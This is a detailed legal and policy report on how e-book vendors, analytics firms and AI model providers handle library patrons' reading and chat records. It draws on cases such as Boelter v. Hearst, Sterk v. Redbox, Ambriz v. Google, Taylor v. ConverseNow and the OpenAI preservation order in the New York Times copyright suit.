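Adobe released version 4.0.1 on October 23, according to its security bulletin (Adobe, 2014), though the American Library Association gives the date as October 24. The only change Adobe described was that the program now sent its data over an encrypted connection. Adobe added that even the earlier version had replaced each user's and device's ID with a unique value. This hid the ID, but a value that stays the same still links everything one person reads, and Adobe says on its privacy page that it uses the value to authenticate the user.

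After the update, EFF's testers no longer saw any reading data leave the machine when they checked with Fiddler, a program that decrypts a computer's own encrypted traffic for inspection. Adobe's software contacted the company only when someone opened a DRM-protected book for the first time, probably to check the license. Hellman had expected the promised patch only to encrypt the logs, which would have hidden them from outsiders while Adobe kept receiving them, and wrote that it would make Adobe's "spying more secret". Adobe had also stopped its logging servers from accepting unencrypted connections, so copies of version 4.0 that nobody had updated could no longer deliver their logs. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in Schneier on Security's *Adobe Book Reader Surveillance* (2014), concluded that "public criticism worked".

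Yet Adobe had not given up the right to collect reading data. Its new privacy page ruled out collection for e-books without DRM but still listed reading time and percentage read among the data collected for all other e-books, which include most library loans. Adobe may have stopped collecting these items but kept permission to resume. Or the program may have sent them only for books that publishers licensed by the hour or by the percentage read, and EFF may not have tested such a book. In either case, the tests covered only one version of the program, and libraries had no commitment from Adobe about what later versions would collect.

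The American Library Association had asked Adobe whether the program needed all the data it collected, and whether Adobe deleted sensitive data soon after use. Adobe's announcement of the update and its new privacy page give no retention period, and neither mentions deleting the logs Adobe had already received. In *ALA welcomes Adobe action; greater attention to reader privacy concerns* (2014), the association accepted that Adobe had fixed the transmission and repeated its concern about how much data all e-book vendors collect and keep.

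### Library loans on the Kindle

Amazon's role in library lending drew far less anger than Adobe's, although Amazon received a fuller record. Since 2011, American patrons have been able to start an OverDrive loan on their library's website and complete it with Amazon, which delivers the book to their Kindle. As Price described it in October 2014, Amazon keeps a permanent record of the loan, knows whether the book was returned early, and stores any of the patron's notes. This information stays on Amazon's servers after the loan ends unless the patron removes it.

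Libraries handle their own records differently. Wellesley's librarians told patrons that they could not look up everything a person had ever borrowed, and did not want to. They admitted that they had no such control over the records for e-books that passed through Amazon, OverDrive and Adobe.

Price asked libraries to tell patrons plainly that Amazon was involved, what data it collected and how to delete it. He did not want them to stop lending to Kindles. He wrote that he had been raising the issue for about four years and that "NOTHING has changed". Adobe had altered its software within three weeks of Hoffelder's post, but Amazon had no comparable fault to fix. It encrypted its customers' reading data and collected it under terms they had accepted. The Kindle arrangement was secure and worked as Amazon intended, so nobody could embarrass the company into changing it by producing a captured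 log.

A patron who connects her library account to ChatGPT, as NYCU Library allows, is in a similar position and may not realize that the library's rules no longer apply.

### The investigation of hoopla

The most recent accusation against a library e-book vendor comes from Labaton Keller Sucharow, an American law firm seeking clients. It is investigating whether hoopla disclosed what users read or watched, along with identifying information, to tracking or analytics companies without proper consent. The firm's *Did Hoopla share your library viewing activity without your consent?* invites people who used hoopla through a library to sign up and says they may be entitled to "up to $2,500 or more". The firm takes a percentage of whatever it recovers, so it has a financial reason to present the claims as promising.

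The firm proposes to bring individual claims in private arbitration rather than a class action in court. When Cord Cutters News' *A Popular Streaming Service May Owe You $2,500* covered the investigation in June 2026, Hoopla had not publicly responded and no court had found any wrongdoing. As of early December 2026, no filed complaint had become public. The firm's page also includes no captured traffic like the traffic Hoffelder published, so the accusation remains unproven.

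According to Hoopla's privacy policy, in force since April 2023, the service uses Google Analytics and outside companies may place cookies on it for targeted advertising. The policy also classes analytics cookies as "essential". It is at least technically plausible that one of these tools receives a book's title together with something that identifies the borrower. The investigation depends on whether this happens, which the policy does not specify.

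Hoopla also limits its promise about outside companies to personal information, which its policy defines as data that can identify a specific user, such as a name or an email address. It may give this information to "trusted third parties" that help run the service if they agree to keep it confidential. The policy treats other data that hoopla collects automatically as a separate category. If hoopla places a device identifier in that category, the confidentiality condition does not cover it. The policy also lets hoopla give "generic or aggregated" visitor information to others for marketing.

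Salo (2026), in *Protecting patrons' privacy with digital vendors*, objects to such clauses because someone with enough other data can often identify the person a supposedly anonymous record describes. She singles out the publisher Cengage, whose policy allows it to use de-identified or aggregated information "without limitation". She also rejects the view that a vendor may collect any data it likes as long as it keeps it in-house, because vendors have not agreed to follow librarians' code of ethics.

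Even a successful claim against hoopla might not help readers of e-books much. The firm relies mainly on a federal law on video records, and in October 2026 several Supreme Court justices seemed reluctant to read that law broadly, according to Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law*. Arbitration is also confidential, so hoopla could pay some users without any library learning what its software had sent. A library could learn some of this sooner by borrowing a film and an e-book on a test account and recording the network traffic.

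## Lawsuits over records passed to vendors

Any claim against hoopla will depend partly on whether an analytics company that receives borrowers' data works for hoopla or for itself. Courts have faced the same question about companies that rent films or sell magazines, which hire other firms to store their records, answer their phones and send their emails. If the law forbids such a company to disclose customers' choices to outsiders, a judge has to decide whether a hired firm is an outsider or, in effect, part of the company.

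Customers have brought these lawsuits under a Michigan law on reading and viewing, a federal law on video and a California law on wiretapping. Each law has at some time let a customer recover $2,500 or more without proving harm, at least ten times the $250 in Michigan's library statute. Sums that large make it worthwhile for law firms to bring class actions, in which one customer sues on behalf of many.

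### Magazine subscribers in Michigan

Michigan's Preservation of Personal Privacy Act, which judges often call the Video Rental Privacy Act, dates from 1988. It covers businesses that sell at retail, rent or lend books, "other written materials" or recordings. These businesses and their employees and agents may not disclose records showing who bought or borrowed what to "any person, other than the customer". The exceptions include the customer's written permission, a court order, and disclosure solely to market goods directly to customers who have received written notice of how to opt out. The original act let a customer recover actual damages or $5,000, whichever was greater, plus costs and attorney's fees. According to WilmerHale's *Wave of Litigation Targets Magazine Publishers for Selling Subscriber Data*, a dozen states have counterparts to the federal video law, and Michigan's goes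 the furthest.

Nobody tested the act's scope for almost 25 years, until subscribers sued the magazine publishers Bauer, Hearst and Time. They alleged that the publishers sold lists of names, home addresses and magazine choices to companies that added other personal data and sold the combined data. The publishers argued that the act did not cover magazines, that they were not retailers, and that subscribers who could show no harm could not sue. In 2013, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan let the claims under the act proceed in *Halaburda v. Bauer Publishing Co., LP*. The judge hesitated over the lack of harm, but could not see why the legislature would require proof of damage when it had offered $5,000 as an alternative.

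Time later won an appeal in a case about magazines that it sold through subscription agents. Judge Batchelder wrote that the customer orders from and pays the agent, which forwards the order to Time. The act covers only sales "at retail". When Kiplinger, another publisher, settled a similar suit, the settlement included only people who had bought a subscription "directly from the publisher". A law that depends on the seller's dealings with its customer can fail to cover a company that reaches the customer through an intermediary, and an assistant's model provider is usually at least that far removed from the patron.

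### Where Hearst's subscriber records went

Josephine James Edwards, a Michigan resident who subscribed to *Good Housekeeping* and other Hearst magazines, testified in *Boelter v. Hearst Communications, Inc* (Judge Torres, 2017) that "what I read is really nobody's business". Hearst admitted that it had sent her identifying details to six companies, or authorized others to send them.

| Recipient | What Hearst supplied | What Hearst got |
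|---|---|---|
| Acxiom | Its whole subscriber database, from mid-2008 | Storage and operation of the database, for a monthly fee that Hearst paid |
| Experian | About 14 to 20 million subscriber records a year | Added details about each person, such as political affiliation |
| Two data cooperatives (names redacted) | Subscriber files and purchase histories | Leads on possible new customers |
| Dunn Data | Customer data every quarter from 2008 to 2013 | $156,000 in total, and discounts |
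| A sixth company (name redacted) | Names and addresses every month | An annual license fee |

Of the six companies, Acxiom looks most like part of Hearst. Hearst owned or licensed everything in the database, and Acxiom could neither use the data for its own purposes nor send it anywhere without Hearst's permission. A cloud host that stores a library's chat transcripts may work on similar terms. Yet the contract called Acxiom an "independent contractor" and denied any relationship of "principal and agent". Companies commonly include such a clause so that neither is liable for the other's mistakes, but it weakens any later argument that the vendor was an agent. Hearst's contracts with Experian and the sixth company had similar clauses. A library that relies on a statutory exception for agents should look for this clause in its own contracts.

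Even a true agent might count as an outsider under the act. The act forbids agents from disclosing records, which suggests that the legislature expected agents to have them. But it also forbids disclosure to anyone except the customer, and an agent is not the customer. Michigan's library statute has the same problem.

Asking who paid whom helps distinguish a service provider from a buyer of records. Hearst paid Acxiom for a service, whereas Dunn Data paid Hearst for records and merged them with government records and other publishers' lists into its own database. This test has limits because records can be exchanged for things other than money. The cooperatives gave Hearst names in return for the names it gave them, and a library that installs a free analytics script may likewise be exchanging its visitors' data for statistics.

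Torres granted each side's motion for summary judgment in part, deciding some points without a trial. She rejected Hearst's argument that Edwards had suffered no injury. In her view, disclosing what a person reads is itself the harm the legislature set out to prevent, so Edwards did not have to show any further harm.

Edwards's lawyers had difficulty proving the transfers even though they could demand documents and question witnesses. One cooperative found no raw files from Hearst about her, only a partial record for her household. The other had a record of her subscription to *Woman's Day*, but its update date was from before Hearst owned the magazine. A library patron without a lawsuit under way has much less access to evidence.

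In March 2015 Hearst stopped sending Experian the titles of subscribers' magazines, and an email from the end of that month mentions removing Michigan names from the data it sent to one cooperative. The email refers only to Michigan, so subscribers in states without a law like Michigan's presumably stayed in the data.

### The settlements and the 2016 amendment

Hearst agreed to pay $50 million. Each subscriber who filed a claim received about $155, according to *$50 Million Settlement for Hearst Magazine Subscriber Privacy Case* (2019) by Bursor & Fisher, the law firm that represented them. The Mayo Foundation for Medical Education and Research later settled for $52.5 million. Miller Law (2024), which announced the deal, called it the largest settlement under the act and said that each class member would automatically receive $586.

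The settlement in *Strano v. Kiplinger Washington Editors, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2023) was a small fraction of what the act allowed. The 17,553 class members could have claimed $5,000 each, or almost $88 million in total. Kiplinger agreed to pay $6.8 million, or about $390 a person, of which about $248 would reach each subscriber after legal fees and other costs. The judge had rejected an earlier version of the settlement because it gave the lead plaintiff $5,000, more than twenty times what the other members would get.

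Publishers paid a small fraction of their possible liability, but far more than library patrons are known to have recovered. The payments don't show which transfers were illegal, because a publisher facing an $88 million claim may settle even if it thinks a judge would treat most of its vendors as part of its own operation.

In May 2016, while several of these suits were under way, the Michigan legislature amended the act. Customers can no longer claim the $5,000, and a new exception permits disclosures "incident to" the ordinary course of business. Judges refused to apply the amendment to earlier records, which is why the Kiplinger class excludes people who subscribed only after July 30, 2016. If an e-book vendor discloses a Michigan patron's loan today, she has to prove the damage the disclosure caused her.

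The new exception could also cover more than disclosures to vendors that do a company's own work. As Torres quotes it, the exception doesn't list permitted activities, so a publisher that sells its subscriber list every month could argue that selling lists is part of its ordinary business. The federal video law has a similar exception but defines it too narrowly for that argument to work.

### Redbox's call center

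In 1987, a video store clerk gave a reporter a list of 146 films that Robert Bork, then a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. Congress responded the next year with the Video Privacy Protection Act (Kunzelman, 2026, *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look*). The act forbids a "video tape service provider" from disclosing what an identifiable customer watched without that customer's informed, written consent. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, courts have applied the act to streaming services, and the damages are $2,500 per violation.

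The act permits disclosures in the "ordinary course of business", which means only "debt collection activities, order fulfillment, request processing, and the transfer of ownership", as quoted by JD Supra. These activities don't include selling a customer list and don't clearly include running a call center. Customers of Redbox, which rented DVDs from kiosks, sued over its call center.

Redbox had hired Stream Global Services to answer customers' calls. If a kiosk charged someone for a film but failed to dispense it, a Stream employee could look up that person's rentals in Redbox's database. The customers argued that "request processing" meant handling a request for a particular film. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit rejected that reading, reasoning that a call for help was also a request. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Sterk v. Redbox Automated Retail, LLC* gives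 the date of the ruling as October 23, 2014. According to Midpage's *Kevin Sterk v. Redbox Automated Retail, LLC*, the ruling covered Stream even though the company might also use the records in training exercises.

Stream had access to the records of customers who never called. Judge Joel Flaum saw "nothing objectionable about Redbox's wholesale disclosure" of everyone's information for use when a call came in (quoted in Law Journal Newsletters, 2014). This is convenient for a company that can't predict who will call, but it makes the exception wider than the work requires, because a call center needs only one customer's record at a time. A library could give its assistant access to a patron's account only after she signs in, and only to the part the task requires.

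The ruling also leaves open how the law applies to companies that only store data. The customers complained that Redbox had given backup tapes to Iron Mountain, a storage company, but the appeals court did not consider this complaint because the customers had not properly preserved it. Storing data is harder to describe as "request processing" than handling a customer's call, although a judge might treat storage as a necessary part of filling orders.

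In a separate suit that began in 2012, Michigan customers challenged Redbox's sharing of records with the same call center, Stream, under their state's act, which at the time had no ordinary-course exception. In *Cain v. Redbox Automated Retail, LLC* (2015), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan considered Stream and three other vendors. ExactTarget emailed receipts, Experian sent marketing emails and Adobe analyzed customers' behavior. Redbox argued that the vendors were its agents and that the judge should read an ordinary-course exception into the act. The judge did not decide either question because he found that the customers had given written permission.

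Customers gave that permission by pressing a button at the kiosk, which meant accepting terms of use that did not address disclosure but mentioned Redbox's privacy policy four times. In the version of the terms that covered most of the rentals, the judge treated only one of the four mentions as binding, a clause on the sixteenth screen in which customers agreed to hold Redbox harmless for any use of their information that the privacy policy allowed. Few people renting a film will read sixteen screens at a kiosk. The policy described how Redbox could *use* information, and the judge interpreted this to include sharing it with vendors that carried out those uses.

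However, the judge said Redbox could not give or sell customer data to anyone for "a use unrelated to Redbox's own business", and he found no evidence that it had. He accepted that Stream's trainees might use customers' records, since training them improved Redbox's service. A model provider that trains on library patrons' questions differs because the improved model serves all of the provider's customers, and the library gets only a small part of the benefit.

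### Salazar v. Paramount

The Supreme Court is now considering whom the federal video privacy law protects. Michael Salazar subscribed to a free newsletter from 247Sports.com, a Paramount site, and watched videos there while logged in to Facebook. He alleges that a tracking script sent Facebook his account ID and the videos he had watched. The act protects a "consumer", defined as someone who rents, buys or subscribes to "goods or services from a video tape service provider". Appeals courts have split two to two on whether a newsletter counts or the goods or services must be video.

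The justices heard the case on October 14, 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Oral Argument* record. They had not announced a decision as of October 19. The court normally decides a term's cases by early July of the following year.

Reporters who covered the argument interpreted it differently. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought the court would probably side with Salazar, perhaps with limits. Law360 stressed some justices' fear that a broad reading of the law would lead to many lawsuits. Both could be right if the court accepts Salazar as a consumer but narrows the law elsewhere. Justice Elena Kagan told Paramount's lawyer that companies could simply get consent or "stop selling people's private information". The lawyer replied sarcastically that they could also put everything behind a paywall.

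If Salazar wins, someone who has borrowed only e-books from hoopla, which also lends films, might qualify as a consumer. The act would still protect only records of what that person watched.

The case is less useful for deciding when a vendor is an outsider. Salazar alleged that Facebook received his viewing history so that companies could target him with advertisements, which does not resemble a call center's work or any of the four permitted activities. Language models raise harder questions because they answer the customer directly, as Stream's employees did, but the company that runs them may also have its own uses for the conversation.

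### Wiretap suits over AI customer service

California's Invasion of Privacy Act prohibits reading or listening to a communication in transit without the consent of all parties. Customers can claim at least $5,000 per violation without proving harm, but the act exempts the parties to the conversation (Privacy World, 2025). When an AI assistant answers a company's phone, the firm that built the assistant also hears the customer. Whether that firm is a third party to the call depends on how a judge applies two decisions from the landline era.

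In the first, from 1975, a man tape-recorded his own telephone conversation and later played the recording to other people. He had not broken this part of the law, because a person always knows that the other party to a call is listening. In the second, from 1985, someone secretly listened to a call between a man and his ex-wife. The California Supreme Court let the claim against the listener proceed, even though the ex-wife had asked the listener to do it. Judges now have to decide whether an AI vendor is more like the tape recorder or the hidden listener.

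Some judges look at what the vendor did with the data. In 2021, a federal judge considered FullStory, whose software let the weight-loss company Noom replay visitors' keystrokes and mouse clicks. FullStory stored the recordings on its own servers, but nobody alleged that the company had used them itself. The judge therefore treated FullStory as an extension of Noom, like a tape recorder that Noom had rented.

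Other judges ask what the vendor *could* do with the data. The statute punishes listening in one clause and use of what the listener learned in another. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, a 2023 case over similar software, the judge argued that the first approach makes the clause on use redundant, because a vendor's use of the data would already decide whether it had listened illegally. The judge also noted that the 1985 court had not asked what the hidden listener meant to do with the conversation.

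*Ambriz v. Google*, decided on February 10, 2025, applied this second test to an AI product. Google's Cloud Contact Center AI can speak to callers or assist a human agent during the call. People who had called Verizon, Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot alleged that Google transcribed and analyzed their calls without telling them it was involved, according to Top Class Actions (2025). The judge refused to dismiss the case because the callers had adequately alleged that Google was capable of using the calls to improve its AI models. ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025) warned companies that capability alone might be enough for such a suit to survive a motion to dismiss.

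Google replied that it had merely supplied Verizon with software, "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder", according to MediaPost's *Google Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*. Judge Rita Lin had dismissed an earlier version of the case because the act exempts telephone companies and their agents, and Google had acted as Verizon's agent, according to *Google’s Cloud Contact Center AI Records Customer Service Calls Without Consent*, a ClassAction.org report. That exemption would not protect a vendor that works for a library.

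Eliza Taylor called a Domino's restaurant to order pizza, heard "Thank you for calling Domino's" and gave her name, address and credit card number. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.*, she alleges that the call had gone to ConverseNow, whose AI voice assistant takes orders for more than a thousand restaurants. On August 11, 2025, Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adopted the capability test and let the case continue.

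ConverseNow argued that it was Domino's tool, and also that it was a party to the conversation because Domino's had routed the call to it. Illston rejected the second argument because callers thought they were speaking to Domino's. In response to the first, she pointed to ConverseNow's website and privacy policy, which described using calls to improve its products. ConverseNow also claimed that nobody has a privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Taylor replied that her complaint was about her name, address and card number.

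The two tests would probably have given the same result in Taylor's case, since she alleged actual use as well as capability. The choice between them matters more when a vendor's contract leaves it free to use recordings for its own purposes but it has not yet done so. In a case about Capital One's phone service, another judge relied on Amazon's terms, which allowed it to use conversations to develop its machine-learning products, and noted no evidence that the service was "incapable" of other uses. By that standard, a vendor that never looks at a recording may still lose because its contract allows it to.

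Read literally, the capability test is too broad. Almost any company that processes a conversation on its own servers could do something else with it, so every cloud service would count as an eavesdropper. Judges have not applied the test that broadly. When customers sued Salesforce over chat software used by the health company Kaiser, the judge applied the capability test but at first found their allegations insufficiently detailed. The claim survived only after they added details of how Salesforce used chats to train AI models and improve its products.

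All these rulings came at an early stage, when a judge must assume that the customer's factual allegations are true. The judges in *Ambriz* and *Taylor* did not find that Google or ConverseNow had broken the law.

### The library assistant's model provider

A patron who asks a library's assistant for books on leaving her husband believes she is writing to the library. The table shows how a court would probably treat the model provider under each approach, depending on what the provider may do with her words. The columns on the Michigan and federal laws assume that each law covers the record.

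| What the provider may do | Michigan's act since 2016 | Federal video law | California: what the vendor did | California: what the vendor could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, store nothing and make no other use | Part of the library's operation | Part of the library's operation | Part of the library's operation | Probably part of the library's operation |
| Answer, and keep logs to detect misuse of its service | Probably part of the library's operation | Probably part of the library's operation | Uncertain | Probably an outsider |
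| Answer, and train its own models on the conversation | Uncertain | Probably an outsider | An outsider if it does train on them | An outsider |

Michigan's act may not apply to the library's own assistant. A public library lends books, but a judge might not consider it "engaged in the business" of lending them. The act fits an e-book vendor such as OverDrive or hoopla better, and would matter if one of them ran its own assistant and sent a patron's loan records to a model provider. Either way, the act protects records of borrowing and buying, so it more plausibly covers the reservation than her opening question.

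The federal law would apply only if the patron asked for a film. The Seventh Circuit's reasoning about Redbox would then help the provider, since answering a patron's request is similar to what Stream did. The reasoning would help less if the provider trained a model on library conversations, because the model would serve all the provider's users, while Stream's training exercises prepared its staff to serve Redbox's customers.

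The logs that providers such as OpenAI keep to detect misuse are the most difficult item in the table. They benefit the library if they make the service safer, but the provider also keeps them to protect itself. A judge who asked what the provider did might see ordinary maintenance of the library's tool, while one who asked what it could do would see a company that holds readable copies of patrons' conversations and has its own reason to keep them.

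A contract that forbids every other use would give the provider a good argument under either test. It may not satisfy a judge who requires that the provider be unable to use the data, because a company can break a promise. Zero data retention is stronger evidence, since the provider can't later use a conversation it no longer has, but the exceptions in the provider's terms would still matter.

The provider's best defense may be that it intercepted no one else's conversation, because the assistant's vendor addressed the prompt to it. ConverseNow's similar argument failed, but Illston described online chat as factually distinct from a telephone call that software intercepts and answers. A written chat with a library falls between the two, because the software does answer the patron directly.

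The library's promise of confidentiality would help the patron. A second section of the California act covers recording, and it protects only conversations that a person could reasonably expect nobody to overhear or record. A judge found that a customer chatting online with Home Depot about products and orders had no such expectation. A library that has promised in writing to keep patrons' questions private would struggle to argue the same about its patrons.

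The library could also become a defendant. California's wiretap section applies to anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" an eavesdropper. That could include the library, or the assistant's vendor, which hired the model provider. At $5,000 per conversation, damages for 10,000 conversations would be $50 million. Taylor sued ConverseNow but not Domino's, and a public library may have defenses that a restaurant chain lacks, but neither is certain to protect the library.

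Consent would remove much of this risk, because both California sections apply only when someone in the conversation has not consented. The library could name the model provider in the chat window, state what the provider keeps and require the patron to accept before she types. A notice that appeared only when she signed in to reserve the book would come too late, because the provider would already have read about her husband.

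## Court orders for records held by an AI provider or bookseller

A notice in the chat window about what a model provider keeps can be accurate at first and later become false, because a court can order the provider to keep more. For four and a half months in 2025, a court order in a copyright lawsuit required OpenAI to save conversations that users had deleted or that its own schedule would have erased. Those users were not parties to the lawsuit.

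### The order to keep deleted conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 27, 2023, alleging that they had copied its articles to train language models and that ChatGPT reproduced the articles for users. Other publishers brought similar suits. To prove that ChatGPT reproduced their work, the publishers wanted its output logs, which hold users' prompts and ChatGPT's answers.

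OpenAI kept consumers' conversations until users deleted them, then erased them within 30 days. It also kept logs from its programming interface (API), which a library's vendor would use to reach the model, for 30 days. In January 2025 the publishers asked Magistrate Judge Ona Wang to stop the deletions. She refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats users wanted deleted. By May OpenAI still had not committed to doing so. Wang's *Order* (2025) of May 13 directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

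Wang's main concern was that the surviving chats might be a biased sample. Three days after her first order, she refused to reconsider it in a second *Order* (2025), where she gave the example of someone who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If such people delete more often than others, a sample of the remaining chats will understate the copying.

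OpenAI (2025) objected on June 3 that nobody had produced evidence of users deleting chats to hide copyright infringement. It already held tens of billions of chats that the publishers could sample. By OpenAI's reading of the publishers' own figures, at least 99.994 percent of the data they wanted saved was irrelevant to their claims. That would still leave up to 60,000 relevant chats in every billion, so the figure is better evidence that the order affected many unrelated people than that it was useless. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on June 26. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

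OpenAI had a better argument about the API. A business that uses it cannot choose individual logs to delete, so the worry about guilty users does not apply. Wang kept the API under the order anyway. There was another reason to do so, since all API logs expire after 30 days and, without the order, no older ones would be left to sample.

The table shows which products the order covered, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), and which ones contributed to the sample of 20 million chats that the publishers later obtained.

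| Product | Had to keep data due for deletion | In the 20 million sample |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team (later Business) | Yes | No |
| API on standard terms | Yes | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | No | No |
| API with zero data retention | No | No |

A library assistant whose vendor used OpenAI's API on standard terms was therefore covered by the order. If on June 1, 2025, a patron had typed her question about leaving her husband, OpenAI would ordinarily have erased its log of it by about July 1. The order required OpenAI to keep the log, so a library that had promised deletion within 30 days would have broken its promise through no action of its own. OpenAI similarly told the court that its API customers rely on its retention terms in dealing with their own customers.

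Zero data retention protected the customers who had it because the order applied to data that OpenAI would otherwise delete, and OpenAI had stored nothing for them. Zero retention protects past conversations from a later order, but a court could still require a provider to start keeping records. In 2007 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-search site that film studios had sued, to start saving visitors' requests that had only passed briefly through its servers' memory.

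The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated October 9, ended OpenAI's duty to save new data as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving the logs of accounts linked to websites the publishers had named. On October 22, OpenAI said that it was keeping data from April to September under a legal hold, that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and that it had not given the data to the Times.

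At a hearing in May, Wang repeatedly said that the order was temporary and that the data would not become public, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). These limits protected users, but users had no part in negotiating them. When someone tried to join the case to object, the court refused on procedural grounds.

### The sample of 20 million chats

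The publishers got a sample of ordinary consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, which left out deleted and temporary chats, as the law firm Anderson Kill notes. They had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI proposed 20 million but then resisted handing over the whole sample. OpenAI says in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) that it offered to search the sample for chats that might contain Times articles and to supply statistics on how people had used ChatGPT, but that the Times refused.

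Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats. She relied on three safeguards, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026): cutting the number of chats from tens of billions, removing identifying details, and a protective order limiting what the lawyers may do with the evidence. She also reasoned that chats without any of the publishers' content could matter to OpenAI's fair use defense. Stein affirmed her orders on January 5, 2026, finding she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

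Both sides overstated their case in public. OpenAI told users that the Times was demanding "your private ChatGPT conversations", though it was removing names and passwords before handing them over. A Times spokesperson replied that "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk", according to Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*. Whether that is true depends on how well OpenAI removes private details, and its first attempt shows how hard this is. In December 2025 OpenAI delivered the sample with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool. Wang put this at over a thousand per chat and called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions in January.

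Lighter redaction leaves more clues. A tool might remove the patron's name and card number from her message but leave in the detail that her husband reads her email. A lawyer in New York could not identify her from what remains, but someone who knew her might.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, after similar de-identification, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) adds that these chats predate a filter OpenAI installed to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. OpenAI told the court that the collections were copies drawn from the same conversation data as the sample. It is unclear whether such copies are deleted when the user deletes the original. A library asking a provider about deletion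 should therefore ask about copies made for testing and research as well as the main log.

The publishers asked for sanctions in July, alleging that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order and had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample as a result (News Plaintiffs, 2026). An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). In August the company accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, 2026, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*). The copyright claims were still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

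### Why the demand goes to whoever has the copy

The Times did not need to find or notify any ChatGPT users, because OpenAI had the records. In a federal civil suit, each side must produce relevant documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and a subpoena can require a company outside the suit to produce documents too. The people described in those documents have no general right to be told first.

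The government has a similar advantage under the third-party doctrine. The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that a bank's customer had no protected interest in the bank's records of his account. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it ruled the same way on the phone numbers a person dials, which the telephone company receives. The court reasoned that people who hand information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it on. Investigators can therefore often get these records with a subpoena, which is easier to obtain than a warrant.

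The Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), requiring a warrant for a week or more of a phone's past locations because such records reveal so much and people can hardly avoid creating them. A federal appeals court had earlier held in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) that the contents of email keep Fourth Amendment protection even though a provider stores them. A patron's question to an assistant is also content, and reveals far more than a dialed number does. The government could argue that an email provider only carries a message to someone else, whereas a model provider's computers process the question and write the reply, much as a bank processes a check. The email comparison seems stronger, since the patron thinks she is writing to her library, but none of these decisions settles whether her question is protected.

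These cases also limit only the government. They would not have helped a ChatGPT user against the Times.

State library laws add some protection, though Daignault and colleagues find that they generally let a library disclose records in response to a court order, subpoena or warrant. Michigan's act also requires the court to first give "the affected library notice of the request and an opportunity to be heard" (quoted in Enberg-Aravena, 2025, *Protecting Privacy, Protecting Democracy*). If investigators send their demand to the model provider instead, and a judge decides that the provider's log is not a library record, the library may never learn of the demand and so have no chance to contest it.

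The provider may also hand over records too readily. Enberg-Aravena explains that an immigration officer can sign an administrative subpoena without a judge, and that the agency must go to court to enforce it if the recipient refuses. In 2010 a New York City high school received one for student records. A lawyer advised the school not to comply, but the city's education department made it hand them over. A library can train only its own staff, not a model provider's, to tell an administrative subpoena from a judicial one.

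### Demands for records of reading

Booksellers and librarians have sometimes fought such demands and won, but the results depended heavily on the state. *Tattered Cover v. City of Thornton* (2002) began after Colorado police found a methamphetamine laboratory in a trailer home, along with two books on making the drug. They also found an empty mailing envelope from the Tattered Cover, a Denver bookstore, in the trash. The police wanted the store's record of what the envelope had contained, to show which resident owned the books. The store refused an administrative subpoena and then went to court to block a search warrant.

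The Colorado Supreme Court ruled for the store under the state's constitution, which it read as protecting readers more than the U.S. Constitution does. Before police search an innocent bookseller's records of a customer's purchases, a judge must hold a hearing at which the store can object, and the police must show a compelling need for the specific record. The court considered whether the police had other ways to prove their case and whether they wanted the record because of what the books said. The police could have checked the books for fingerprints or interviewed more witnesses, and their theory depended on what the customer had chosen to read.

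Much of that reasoning would apply to a patron's questions to an assistant. But the ruling concerns booksellers in one state, and it required a store owner willing to litigate for two years.

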